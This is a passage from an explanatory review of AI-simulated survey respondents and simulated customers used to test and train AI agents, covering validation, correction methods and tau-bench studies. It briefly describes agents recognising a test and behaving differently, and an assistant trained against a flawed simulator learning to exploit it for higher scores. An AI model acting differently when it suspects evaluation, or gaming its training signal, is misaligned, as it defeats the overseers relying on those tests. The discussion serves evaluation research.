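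- Compare the simulator with simple guesses, such as predicting an improvement every time, and estimate how often the real tests would agree with themselves if repeated.
- Decide in advance how large an error is acceptable, based on the smallest effect that would change the decision. Zerhoudi accepts a simulated difference only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its error lies within such a margin. With a margin of ten points, 20% of the simulated differences between countries passed, 32% failed and the rest were too uncertain to judge.
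- Simulate a test of two identical pages, which should show no effect, and then one with an obvious fault, such as a doubled delivery charge. When Li and Ji reversed the message of an intervention, the predicted beliefs generally moved in the right direction but the predicted actions did not.
- Compare how many real and simulated visitors leave at each step, separately for each version.
- Ask the simulated shoppers about things the page can't change, such as their income. If the answers differ between versions, the simulated population has drifted.

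Adding simulated shoppers reduces random error but doesn't correct bias in the simulator, so the result may look precise and still be wrong. In Shopify's tests, accuracy barely improved beyond about 300 shoppers per shop.

A simulator that passes these checks may still be wrong about a new kind of change. In *Validating language models as study participants*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman criticises researchers who reproduce some human results and then argue that the model can stand in for people across the whole field. Persson and colleagues make the same point about A/B tests. They recommend a small pilot with real people, which is more useful the newer the change is and the more serious a mistake would be.

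Until a simulator has such a record, its safest use is to choose which designs to test first on real visitors. The team should also test a few of the designs the simulator ranked low, because otherwise it can't learn how many good ones the simulator is rejecting. Hut and Masoero warn that the rejected designs may include ones that help customers the simulator represents poorly, such as infrequent customers.

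## Correcting simulated results with human data

People usually simulate answers to a question because nobody has asked real people yet, so they have no human result to check the simulation against. One easy precaution is to ask several models and distrust the results where they disagree.

Zerhoudi tested this on 60 questions from international opinion surveys, covering 12 countries. Six models answered repeatedly as a random person from each country. They included GPT-4o and Mistral Large but none of the strongest models of late 2026. Zerhoudi used the average of the models' results as the estimate, and their average distance from it as the measure of disagreement. An estimate counted as wrong if it missed the human figure by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for sampling error.

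The test used AUC, which is the probability that the models disagreed more about a randomly chosen wrong estimate than about a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Disagreement had an AUC of 0.87 for contrasts (here, differences between two countries) but only 0.71 for levels (shares within one country).

Running a single model many times is a poor substitute for comparing different models. For five of the six models, variation in the model's own answers had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58 for its contrasts, while disagreement between models had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80 on the same estimates.

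### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. In this invented example, three models estimate how many people in two countries support a policy:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model A | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Model B | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Model C | 56% | 77% | 21 points |

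The models agree closely about each country, but all of them are 13 to 17 points too high. The error is about the same in both countries, so subtracting one country's share from the other's removes most of it. The errors that remain in the difference are more often specific to one model, so disagreement between models reveals them.

In Zerhoudi's data, 58% of the error variance was common to all six models. About two thirds of this was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when countries were compared. The rest, about a fifth of the total error variance, varied between countries and stayed hidden.

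If models make the same error in every country, researchers can also measure it in some countries and subtract it in others. Zerhoudi calculated how far the models' average was off for each answer in seven countries, then subtracted that amount from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. Subtracting amounts calculated from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6 points, so the improvement came from correcting errors specific to each question. But the method requires real answers to the same question from other countries, and it doesn't improve estimates of differences, because a constant error already cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another.

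For contrasts, a team could send those with the most disagreement to human respondents and keep the simulated results for the rest. Zerhoudi simulated this by removing the fifth with the most disagreement. About half of the remaining contrasts were too uncertain to judge. Of the others, 54.8% were wrong by more than ten points, down from 63.7% before the removal. Disagreement can therefore help a team decide which contrasts to check first, but those with less disagreement still need checking.

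### What a simulator is worth in people

Stronger models also make similar errors. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, tested sixteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

The paper's main contribution is a measure that anyone planning a survey can use. A simulator is worth r respondents if its predictions are as accurate, on average, as the results from r randomly chosen people:

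r = V ÷ G

G is the simulator's squared error, summed over the answer options and averaged over the questions. V is the variance of one person's answer, p(1 − p), summed and averaged the same way, where p is the share of people choosing an option. On a question that splits people 60/40, V is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A simulator that misses both shares by ten points has a G of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, which is the squared error expected from a random sample of 0.48/0.02 = 24 people.

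The test covered 961 questions from seven large survey programmes. Thirteen models stated percentages, and for the three smallest the team used the probabilities of the answer options instead. These are the results:

| Source of the prediction | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 4 |
| Another population's real answer to the question | 10 |
| Five open models, 7 to 27 billion parameters | 6 to 8 |
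| Claude Fable 5.2, the best model | 23 |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 |

Together, the sixteen models would have been worth 207 people if their errors had been unrelated. Adding a second model to a stronger one typically raised the stronger model's worth by 2.7%, about as much as running the stronger model twice.

On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, single models were worth 7 to 49 people. These polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better. Some of the models' results on older surveys may come from memorised data. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey but only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes.

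Bang and colleagues also give a rule for combining a simulator with a human sample, which is to count it as r extra respondents:

estimate = (n × people's share + r × simulator's share) ÷ (n + r)

If a survey of 100 people gives 40% and a simulator as informative as 23 people gives 52%, weighting the two results 100 to 23 gives an estimate of 42.2%. Over many questions, such estimates are as accurate as those from 123 people. On a single question, the estimate can easily be worse than the one from the 100 people alone, and a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. The simulator adds the equivalent of 23 people whatever the size of the survey, which more than doubles a sample of 20 but makes little difference to a sample of 1,000.

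### Using real answers to other questions

A second model is nearly useless when it makes the same errors as the first. But shared error can help when one model makes the same error on two related questions, because a real human answer to one question shows how far off the model's answer to the other is likely to be.

Suppose a simulator predicts that 60% of the public and 72% of women under 30 support a law, and a poll then finds that 50% of the public do. The simulator was ten points too high for the public, so it is probably too high for young women as well. Adding the 12-point gap it predicted between young women and the public to the real 50% gives an estimate of 62% for young women.

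Bang and colleagues tested this kind of correction on twenty groups in weekly US polls. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates alone were as accurate as polling 27 members of the group. Using the public's real answer as the estimate for every group was as accurate as polling 15. Adding the model's predicted gap between the group and the public to that answer raised the figure to 116, and putting the public's real answer in the prompt and asking the model for the group's answer raised it to 163.

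Adding real results for other questions in the same survey to the prompt also helped. Three results raised the model's worth for the whole public from 31 to 39 people, and results for half the survey's questions raised it to 51. Adding twelve more models had raised it only to 33. Results from other pollsters in the same week made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come mainly from more recent news. The benefit was largest when the prompt included the result for a closely related question, such as a rating of another politician on the same scale.

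These gains are striking and cost very little, though most of the evidence comes from one pollster's surveys around a US election. They don't justify leaving questions out of a survey to save on interviews. With a budget of 50 interviews per question, asking 50 people everything and pooling their answers with the model's was as accurate as surveying 81 people, while asking 100 people half the questions and simulating the other half was as accurate as surveying 72. A pollster's result for the same question from a few weeks earlier was, on its own, as accurate as surveying 286 people, far better than any simulator that had not seen it.

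### Prediction-powered inference

The pooling rule works on average over many questions. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the simulator on a single question, using people's answers to that question. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies PPI to studies that combine human and simulated participants. It treats the human answers as the gold standard and the model's predictions as "potentially informative observations".

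The procedure for estimating an average has four steps:

1. Ask a random sample of people the question and record their backgrounds.
2. Have the simulator predict each person's answer from the background, without seeing the real one.
3. Have it predict answers for a much larger group from the same population, whose backgrounds are known but who have not been asked.
4. Take the average prediction for the large group and add the average difference between the real and predicted answers in the small one.

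Suppose the simulator predicts that 62% of a group of 10,000 would say yes. In a separate sample of 400 people, it predicts 60%, but only 51% actually say yes. The simulator was nine points too high where its error could be measured, so the estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%. In symbols:

estimate = F + (Y − f)

F is the average prediction for the large group, f is the average prediction for the small one, and Y is the average real answer.

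The simulator's bias appears in both F and f, and *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that it cancels on average because the two averages have the same expected value. The estimate is therefore right on average even when the simulator is badly biased.

The cancellation depends on the large group coming from the same population as the sample. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) takes its large group from the American Community Survey, a huge official survey that records people's backgrounds but not their opinions. Ten thousand invented personas would not work, because a difference between F and f could then come from how the personas were invented.

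### How much precision the simulator adds

The same estimate can be written as Y + (F − f), or 51 + (62 − 60), which is the human result plus a correction from the simulator. The simulator predicted that 60% of the sample and 62% of the larger group would say yes, which suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too few people inclined to say yes.

This adjustment is useful only if the predictions reflect real differences between people. If they don't, the two points are just noise. PPI therefore usually gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

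estimate = Y + λ(F − f)

A weight of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 gives the original version. If simulated answers vary as much as real ones, the best weight is

λ = ρN ÷ (n + N)

Here ρ is the correlation between people's real and predicted answers, n is the number of people asked and N is the size of the large group. The estimate is then as precise as one from this many people without a simulator:

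n ÷ (1 − ρ²N ÷ (n + N))

With 400 people and 10,000 simulated answers, the results are:

| Correlation | Best weight | People it is worth, best weight | People it is worth, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 416 | 244 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 527 | 385 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 1,040 | 909 |

The simulator adds the equivalent of 640 people if the correlation is 0.8, but only 16 if it is 0.2, which is roughly what the Columbia twins averaged in new studies. At 0.2, the best-weighted estimate is 51.4%, hardly different from the 51% estimated from the 400 people alone.

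At a correlation of 0.2, using the full, unweighted adjustment is worse than using no simulator. The variance of the difference between a real and a predicted answer is 2(1 − ρ) = 1.6 times that of the answer itself, so the correction adds more noise than the simulator removes. In this example, the unweighted adjustment helps only if the correlation is above 0.52.

More simulated answers can't make up for a weak correlation. Even an unlimited number would raise the 416 only to 417. Simulated answers that vary too little are less of a problem here, because the best weight adjusts for their spread.

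### The gains in real studies

So far, PPI has usually added much less than the last row of the table shows. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In one study by Broska and colleagues, 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size of 10,000 human decisions to at most 11,275. Another team used 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

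Wei and Zhu tested PPI on 83 health and opinion measures from two US surveys. With conventional prediction programs trained on survey answers, PPI estimated averages as precisely as a sample about 7% to 12% larger would have without it. Language models gave smaller gains. Gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, and smaller for estimates of how an outcome varies with age or education.

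One reason is that people are hard to predict by any method. Wei and Zhu describe a competition in which 160 teams predicted how children's lives had turned out by age 15, using thousands of earlier facts about each family. The best prediction of material hardship explained about 23% of the variation. By the formula above, even a prediction that accurate would improve a survey only as much as adding 30% more people.

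A gain of 10% can still matter when each participant is expensive, as in a medical study. For an ordinary online survey, recruiting another 40 people may be simpler. Hullman and colleagues warn that a sample large enough to measure the simulator's bias reliably may already be large enough to answer the research question.

A survey with many questions can save more by assigning more of its human respondents to the questions where the simulator's errors vary most from person to person. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, predict which questions these will be from past surveys that have both human and simulated answers, so the new survey doesn't need a pilot.

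### Whether past success can justify a new result

Many researchers skip the correction and trust a simulator because it has reproduced known human results. The Centaur team, for example, wrote that their model can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. They accept it for many exploratory tasks, such as choosing which study design to try first, but not for confirmatory research, which tests whether a stated hypothesis is true.

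Hullman and colleagues object that a simulator can be accurate overall and still give a wrong answer to the question under study. For example, its errors about two parties can cancel out in the total but distort the gap between them. They cite a test in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but when researchers used the labels in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

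To use simulated answers without correction, a researcher would need to know that the model had not seen similar studies in training and that its errors would not change the estimate. The second is nearly impossible to establish without the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Hullman and colleagues argue that corrected simulations can support confirmatory claims because researchers can measure the simulator's error using human participants in the same study. This works only if the two groups come from the same population, the model was not trained on the participants' answers, and there are enough participants to measure the error. Similarly, *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which presents a simulator for personality questionnaires, recommends it for screening questions before a human pilot but rules it out as the sole evidence in confirmatory work.

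A team that uses simulation to look for promising ideas may spend its budget for human studies on many that don't work. In a replication project covering 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Persson and colleagues examine what is needed to predict the result of a new A/B test from old ones. A company can use past tests to learn how simulated outcomes relate to real ones, then use that relationship to correct the simulated outcomes of a new test. On the Upworthy headlines, GPT-4o-mini recovered 39% of the real effect without this correction and between 62% and 68% with flexible versions of it. The paper shows only that the remaining gap could be due to chance, though it describes the gap as closed.

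The method assumes that the simulated outcome captures everything about the change that affects real people, and that its relation to the real outcome is the same in the new test as in the old ones. Suppose a shop has learned this relation from tests of product descriptions, and now tests a page that takes three seconds longer to load because it contains a large video. Simulated shoppers who read only the page's text don't experience the wait, so the new prediction could be wrong even if the predictions for all the old tests were right.

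Persson and colleagues therefore conclude that A/B tests on language models are correct "only by assumption", whereas tests on people are correct by design. Their numerical example is weaker than their argument, because the method missed the effect of a new change by 0.14, only slightly more than its error of 0.12 for the old one.

A simulator's accuracy may not carry over even between much more similar tasks. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found that a set-up that reproduced one simple feature of a data set well did not reliably reproduce others.

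Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, are more optimistic. They show that past studies can provide a valid margin of error for a new question without any new human data, if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones. Questions are exchangeable if they were equally likely to come in any order, so there is no reason to expect an unusually large error on the new one.

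Suppose a company has 39 past questions with both human and simulated results. For each question, it subtracts the simulated share from the human share. To get a 90% interval for a new question, it drops the highest and lowest gaps, then adds the lowest and highest of those that remain to the new simulated result. If the remaining gaps run from −18 to +6 points, a simulated 62% becomes an interval from 44% to 68%. The interval is wide, and it extends further below 62% than above it because the simulated results have usually been too high.

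Tan and Zrnic tried this on the simulated election-survey respondents of Bisbee and colleagues, using 33 results from an earlier wave of the survey to correct the simulated results for a later one. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as real were far too narrow and missed the true averages. The widened intervals contained the true averages about 85% of the time, as intended.

The guarantee holds on average over questions of the same kind, so the interval could be right for nearly all questions about the economy and wrong for most of those about religion. Tan and Zrnic also show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the new question becomes less like the old ones, but nobody can measure by how much without human answers to the new question. A shop with a long record of simulated headline tests could reasonably use this method for its next headline, but would have little basis for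 using it on its first change to delivery charges.

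## Testing AI agents with simulated users

A company can't test a new customer-service agent on recorded chats, because the customers in them were replying to the old agent. The test needs replies to what the new agent writes, and in nearly all published tests a language model generates them.

*τ-bench* (tau-bench), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), is the best-known test of this kind. It has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. In one shop task, the simulated customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

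The agent never sees these instructions. It has a written policy and tools, which are functions for looking up and changing orders in the shop's database. The two models chat until the simulated customer produces a stop marker. A program then compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced, and searches the agent's replies for any information the customer needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. An agent that exchanges the keyboard for a clicky one without backlighting fails, even if the customer seemed happy.

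This makes scoring easy and consistent, but the final database also depends on what the customer said, so an agent fails if the customer forgets to mention the thermostat. Chen also points out that the simulated customer stops only when its goal is satisfied, so it can't change its mind about the exchange.

### Why the customer is usually a model

Yao and colleagues put the cost of one task at $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. A person needs about nine minutes per task, which would cost roughly $3 to $10 at the hourly rates in Kang's thesis.

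A thorough test also needs many conversations. The τ-bench measure of reliability, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. An agent with an 80% chance on every task has a pass^8 of only 17% (0.8⁸). Running all 165 tasks eight times takes 1,320 conversations, which would take people about 200 hours for every new version of the agent. Different people would also behave differently, making two versions harder to compare.

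Newer tests also use simulated users. *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers a range of customer services, runs without human participants. Sierra, the company behind the original *𝜏-bench*, released *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026. It corrects faulty tasks that outside audits had found and adds simulated phone callers with accents, background noise and adjustable patience. The voice agents that Sierra tested completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and no interruptions, but 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. An agent's score therefore depends partly on which customers the designers choose to simulate.

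### Replacing the simulated customer with people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulated customer between two tests could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement in the agent. Part of the difference may arise because the newer models' training data included τ-bench tasks.

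The team then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer. Each person did four of 18 shop tasks. To choose the 18, the team had run candidate tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The selected tasks had six levels of difficulty and an average simulated success rate of 50%.

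With US participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, only about five points less. But the results differed much more within the levels. Calibration error measures this:

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated users|, summed over the levels

Here w is the share of the human conversations at each level. These are the two levels with the largest gaps:

| Successes in five simulated runs | Success, simulated users | Success, US participants | Gap (points) |
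|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 |
| Three | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 |
| Average of the two | 30% | 34.9% | 25.9 |

The two averages, 30% and 34.9%, are close because the errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. Calibration error ignores the sign, so it is 25.9 points for these two levels. Across all six levels, it is 15.1 points.

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks and better on moderately hard ones. The evidence for the first claim is weak. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The team picked tasks with no successes, so it probably included some on which the agent had been unlucky, and a second set of simulated runs would also have scored above 0%. Bad luck doesn't explain the gap at the 60% level as easily, but the 60% figure comes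 from only 15 simulated conversations, so its standard error is about 13 points.

### Dialect and age

The US participants were either White people who mostly spoke Standard American English or Black people who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE), by their own description. The agent did much worse with the second group:

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
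|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |

The overall 11.2-point difference remained statistically significant after the team controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people.

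The simulated success rate of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of AAVE. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not learn that its agent served AAVE speakers so much worse.

The study doesn't establish why. Both groups wrote messages of similar length. The agent chose the right action but got the details wrong in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for the other group. For example, it exchanged the right item for the wrong version. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, and the study didn't test the same messages reworded in the other dialect.

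Among people aged 18 to 34, the success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. Calibration errors in these countries ranged from 15.6 to 18.9.

Small groups inflate calibration error because chance gaps in either direction add to the error instead of cancelling out. If forty people each do four tasks, there are about 27 conversations per level. With so few, even a perfect simulator would show an average gap of seven or eight points by chance. Differences of two or three points between age groups therefore mean little. The contrast between 11.7 and 20.3 is more reliable because each figure is based on more than 100 people.

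The reasons for failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated-user failures and 24.5% of the human-user failures, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations would put too much effort into the agent's execution and too little into handling customers who are unclear or leave something out.

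The experiment's setup may have caused some of the users' mistakes, though. A participant who reads about someone else's keyboard can easily skip a line, whereas a real customer knows what they bought. The agent might therefore do better with real customers than with these participants.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people in the United States playing the customer and GPT-5.2 as the agent, collecting three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks and agent with 31 language models in place of the people.

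The team's User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four compare the simulator's behaviour with people's: its style, how it gives information, how it asks for and expresses clarity, and how it reacts when things go wrong. Each combines several measured behaviours, scored as

100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is people's. GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, so it scores 48 for politeness.

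The fifth score is 100 × (1 − calibration error), with the error written as a fraction. Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks by the agent's average success over all 31 simulators, which largely avoids picking unlucky tasks. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's.

| Who played the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Success rates | Ratings | Index |
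|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8b | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, near the bottom, matched people's success rates as closely as one group of people matched another. The success-rate column is therefore more useful than the index for estimating only a success rate. The match could still be a coincidence, since Claude's errors might cancel out with this agent but not with another.

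In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reused 483 of the human conversations and reached a similar conclusion with other simulators. The simulators that sounded most human were not necessarily the best at reproducing when and how the agent failed.

More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. OpenAI's newer models, however, tended to score higher than its older ones. The study includes no models from the second half of 2026.

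### Four differences in behaviour

The largest difference was in style. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 1.0%.

Simulators also packed more information into each message. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added, before the agent asked again, that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight messages to finish the task and GPT-4o needed three.

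Some simulators sounded more hesitant than people, and others sounded more certain. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, even when its instructions were clear. UserLM-8b did so in only 3.0% and used phrases like "definitely" ten times as often as people.

Finally, simulators were too accommodating when a conversation went wrong. In an airline task, one person told the agent bluntly and repeatedly that it had the wrong reservation. When the agent told GPT-4o, which was playing the user, that a reservation was for a different trip, GPT-4o apologised and asked it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. This difference is the hardest to measure because the index counts words such as "useless" and "instead" whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

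### Inflated ratings

After each conversation, people rated the agent in a survey. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and scored the experience much higher than people did. On a three-option scale for how human the agent seemed, its average was 1.11 points higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. Its overall ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did.

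People also often disagreed with the database check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of these disagreements probably come from errors in the original τ-bench tasks, or from acceptable solutions that the check counts as failures. But customers see only what the agent tells them, so they won't notice that it ordered the wrong keyboard until the parcel arrives. A company needs to measure both customer satisfaction and whether orders are correct.

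### Why the specialised simulators ranked low

Four of the 31 models were trained specifically to imitate users or sound human, and scored only 46.9 to 67.2. UserLM-8b, which was trained on people's chats with a general assistant, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

The agent succeeded less often with each of the four simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, such as exchanging the keyboard only under certain conditions, rather than to greater realism. The simulators' low index scores support that explanation. But all four are small models trained on other material, including fiction and online opinions, so the result is weak evidence about how a simulator trained on customer-service conversations would perform.

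Changing the prompt didn't solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

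Seshadri and colleagues found that changing the simulated customer's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the customer to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of AAVE but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indian participants but increased it by 8.6 for Kenyans. These differences are hard to interpret because the team sorted the tasks into levels again after each prompt change. With the politeness prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. But even if the five runs were repeated with the same prompt, a task that the agent solves half the time would change level about three times out of four.

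### Do simulated users make the test easier?

Both studies found that simulated customers were more polite than people and that agents usually did better with them overall. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, less often than with most of the general-purpose simulators, and 77.8% of the time with the most favourable one.

The studies differ on the hardest tasks, where Seshadri and colleagues found simulated customers harder to satisfy than real ones. The way they selected tasks probably explains much of that result. They also used GPT-4o as the customer, which had given one of the lowest success rates of the four models they compared, so another model might have made the simulated customers seem easier to satisfy.

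A simulator can also make the test easier for one agent than for another. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle a user's emotions, used Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulated users. Each gave higher scores to its own model. With those scores excluded, the two simulators' rankings had a correlation of 0.93. Their correlations with a human ranking were lower, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

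*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people had an agent build things like web apps and games. The simulator that best reproduced the real users' ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users. Its ranking reached an agreement of 0.67 with theirs, where 1 means the same order.

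Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also sabotaged simulated users in ten ways, such as telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent, and checked whether existing measures of realism gave the sabotaged versions lower scores. Three sets of measures each detected five or six of the ten faults. The behavioural measures from the User-Sim Index detected none, though they were designed for customer service and may do better there. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also chosen the faults. One of these measures gave higher scores to users who stopped too early, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real ones.

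### Looking for faults

Simulated customers can expose an agent's mistakes even if they aren't typical of real customers. In *SAGE*, Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a robotics company's sales agent with simulated customers who had a business profile and access to the company's product information. A language model identified an average of 38.6 distinct faults in 150 simulated conversations, compared with 14.0 in 150 conversations with real customers. When the simulated customers didn't have the product information, the average was only 13.6.

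In one conversation, a simulated farmer asked how long a delivery robot took to charge. The agent answered three hours, but the company's documents listed 5.5 hours. A developer can fix this error without knowing how many real customers would ask that question.

The counts are approximate, since about a quarter of the faults the model listed didn't match those found by human experts. They also don't measure how often customers run into each fault, so a company could fix all 38 and still miss a fault that affects most of its callers.

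### Can the agent tell that the customer is simulated?

A test is a poor guide to how an agent will treat real customers if the agent recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes ways to measure this recognition in coding tasks. In one method, a model reads a record of a test and a record of real use and has to pick out the test. The researchers also count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test.

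Simulated customers write in ways that could reveal to an agent that it is being tested. When GPT-5-mini played the customer, 59% of its messages contained a dash, compared with 1.7% of people's messages. An agent could also recognise a test from an artificial database or an unusually tidy task. Neither τ-bench study measured whether the agent suspected a test, so they provide no direct evidence that unrealistic customers cause agents to recognise one.

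The human conversations from those studies would allow a good experiment, because the task, policy and database stayed the same and only the customer changed. Researchers could ask a model which of two conversations had a simulated customer, then check whether agents that detect the simulation also behave differently. Detecting it would probably affect whether an agent obeys a rule that the customer wants it to break more than whether it finds the right order.

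### A procedure for testing an agent

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. A team could do this as follows:

1. Run every agent with at least three simulators from different developers, and leave out results where the agent and the simulator come from the same one. Report the range of success rates as well as the average. Keep the simulators unchanged when comparing versions of an agent.
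2. Select tasks for the human study from every subject the agent handles, including easy and hard ones. Use one set of simulated runs to sort them by difficulty and a fresh set to calculate the simulated success rates, so that lucky and unlucky runs don't distort the comparison.
3. Recruit people from the groups who will use the agent, preferably customers with real requests, and report success and calibration error for each group. Measuring the difference between two groups to within ten points takes about 190 conversations per group, or roughly 30 hours of people's time. It takes more if each person has several conversations.
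4. Check whether people and simulators put the agents in the same order, and read failed conversations of both kinds to see whether the causes match. If the order differs, go by the human results.
5. Sabotage a simulator on purpose, for instance by telling it to accept a wrong refund, and confirm that the measures of realism detect it.
6. Use one set of human conversations to improve the simulator and a different set, from different people, to test it. Repeat the human study after a major change to the agent.

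## Training AI assistants against simulated users

Developers usually train assistants on single replies, which does little to encourage questions that help only later in a conversation. To encourage them, developers can have the assistant hold whole conversations with a simulated user. A judge model scores each conversation, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant to raise its scores.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues needed about 100,000 simulated conversations to train each assistant. The simulator and the judges had access to the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the conversation. The assistant held five conversations from each starting point, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO compared their scores.

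### Why a simulator's errors matter more in training

In a test, a simulator's errors only distort the assistant's score, but in training the assistant adapts to them. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant can respond to a vague request in two ways:

| | Score with real users | Score with simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a question first | 7 | 7 |
| Send a long draft at once | 5 | 8 |

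If an assistant always asks first, testing it with the simulator would give the correct score. But training it against the same simulator would teach it to send drafts instead, which would raise its simulated score to 8 but lower its real score to 5.

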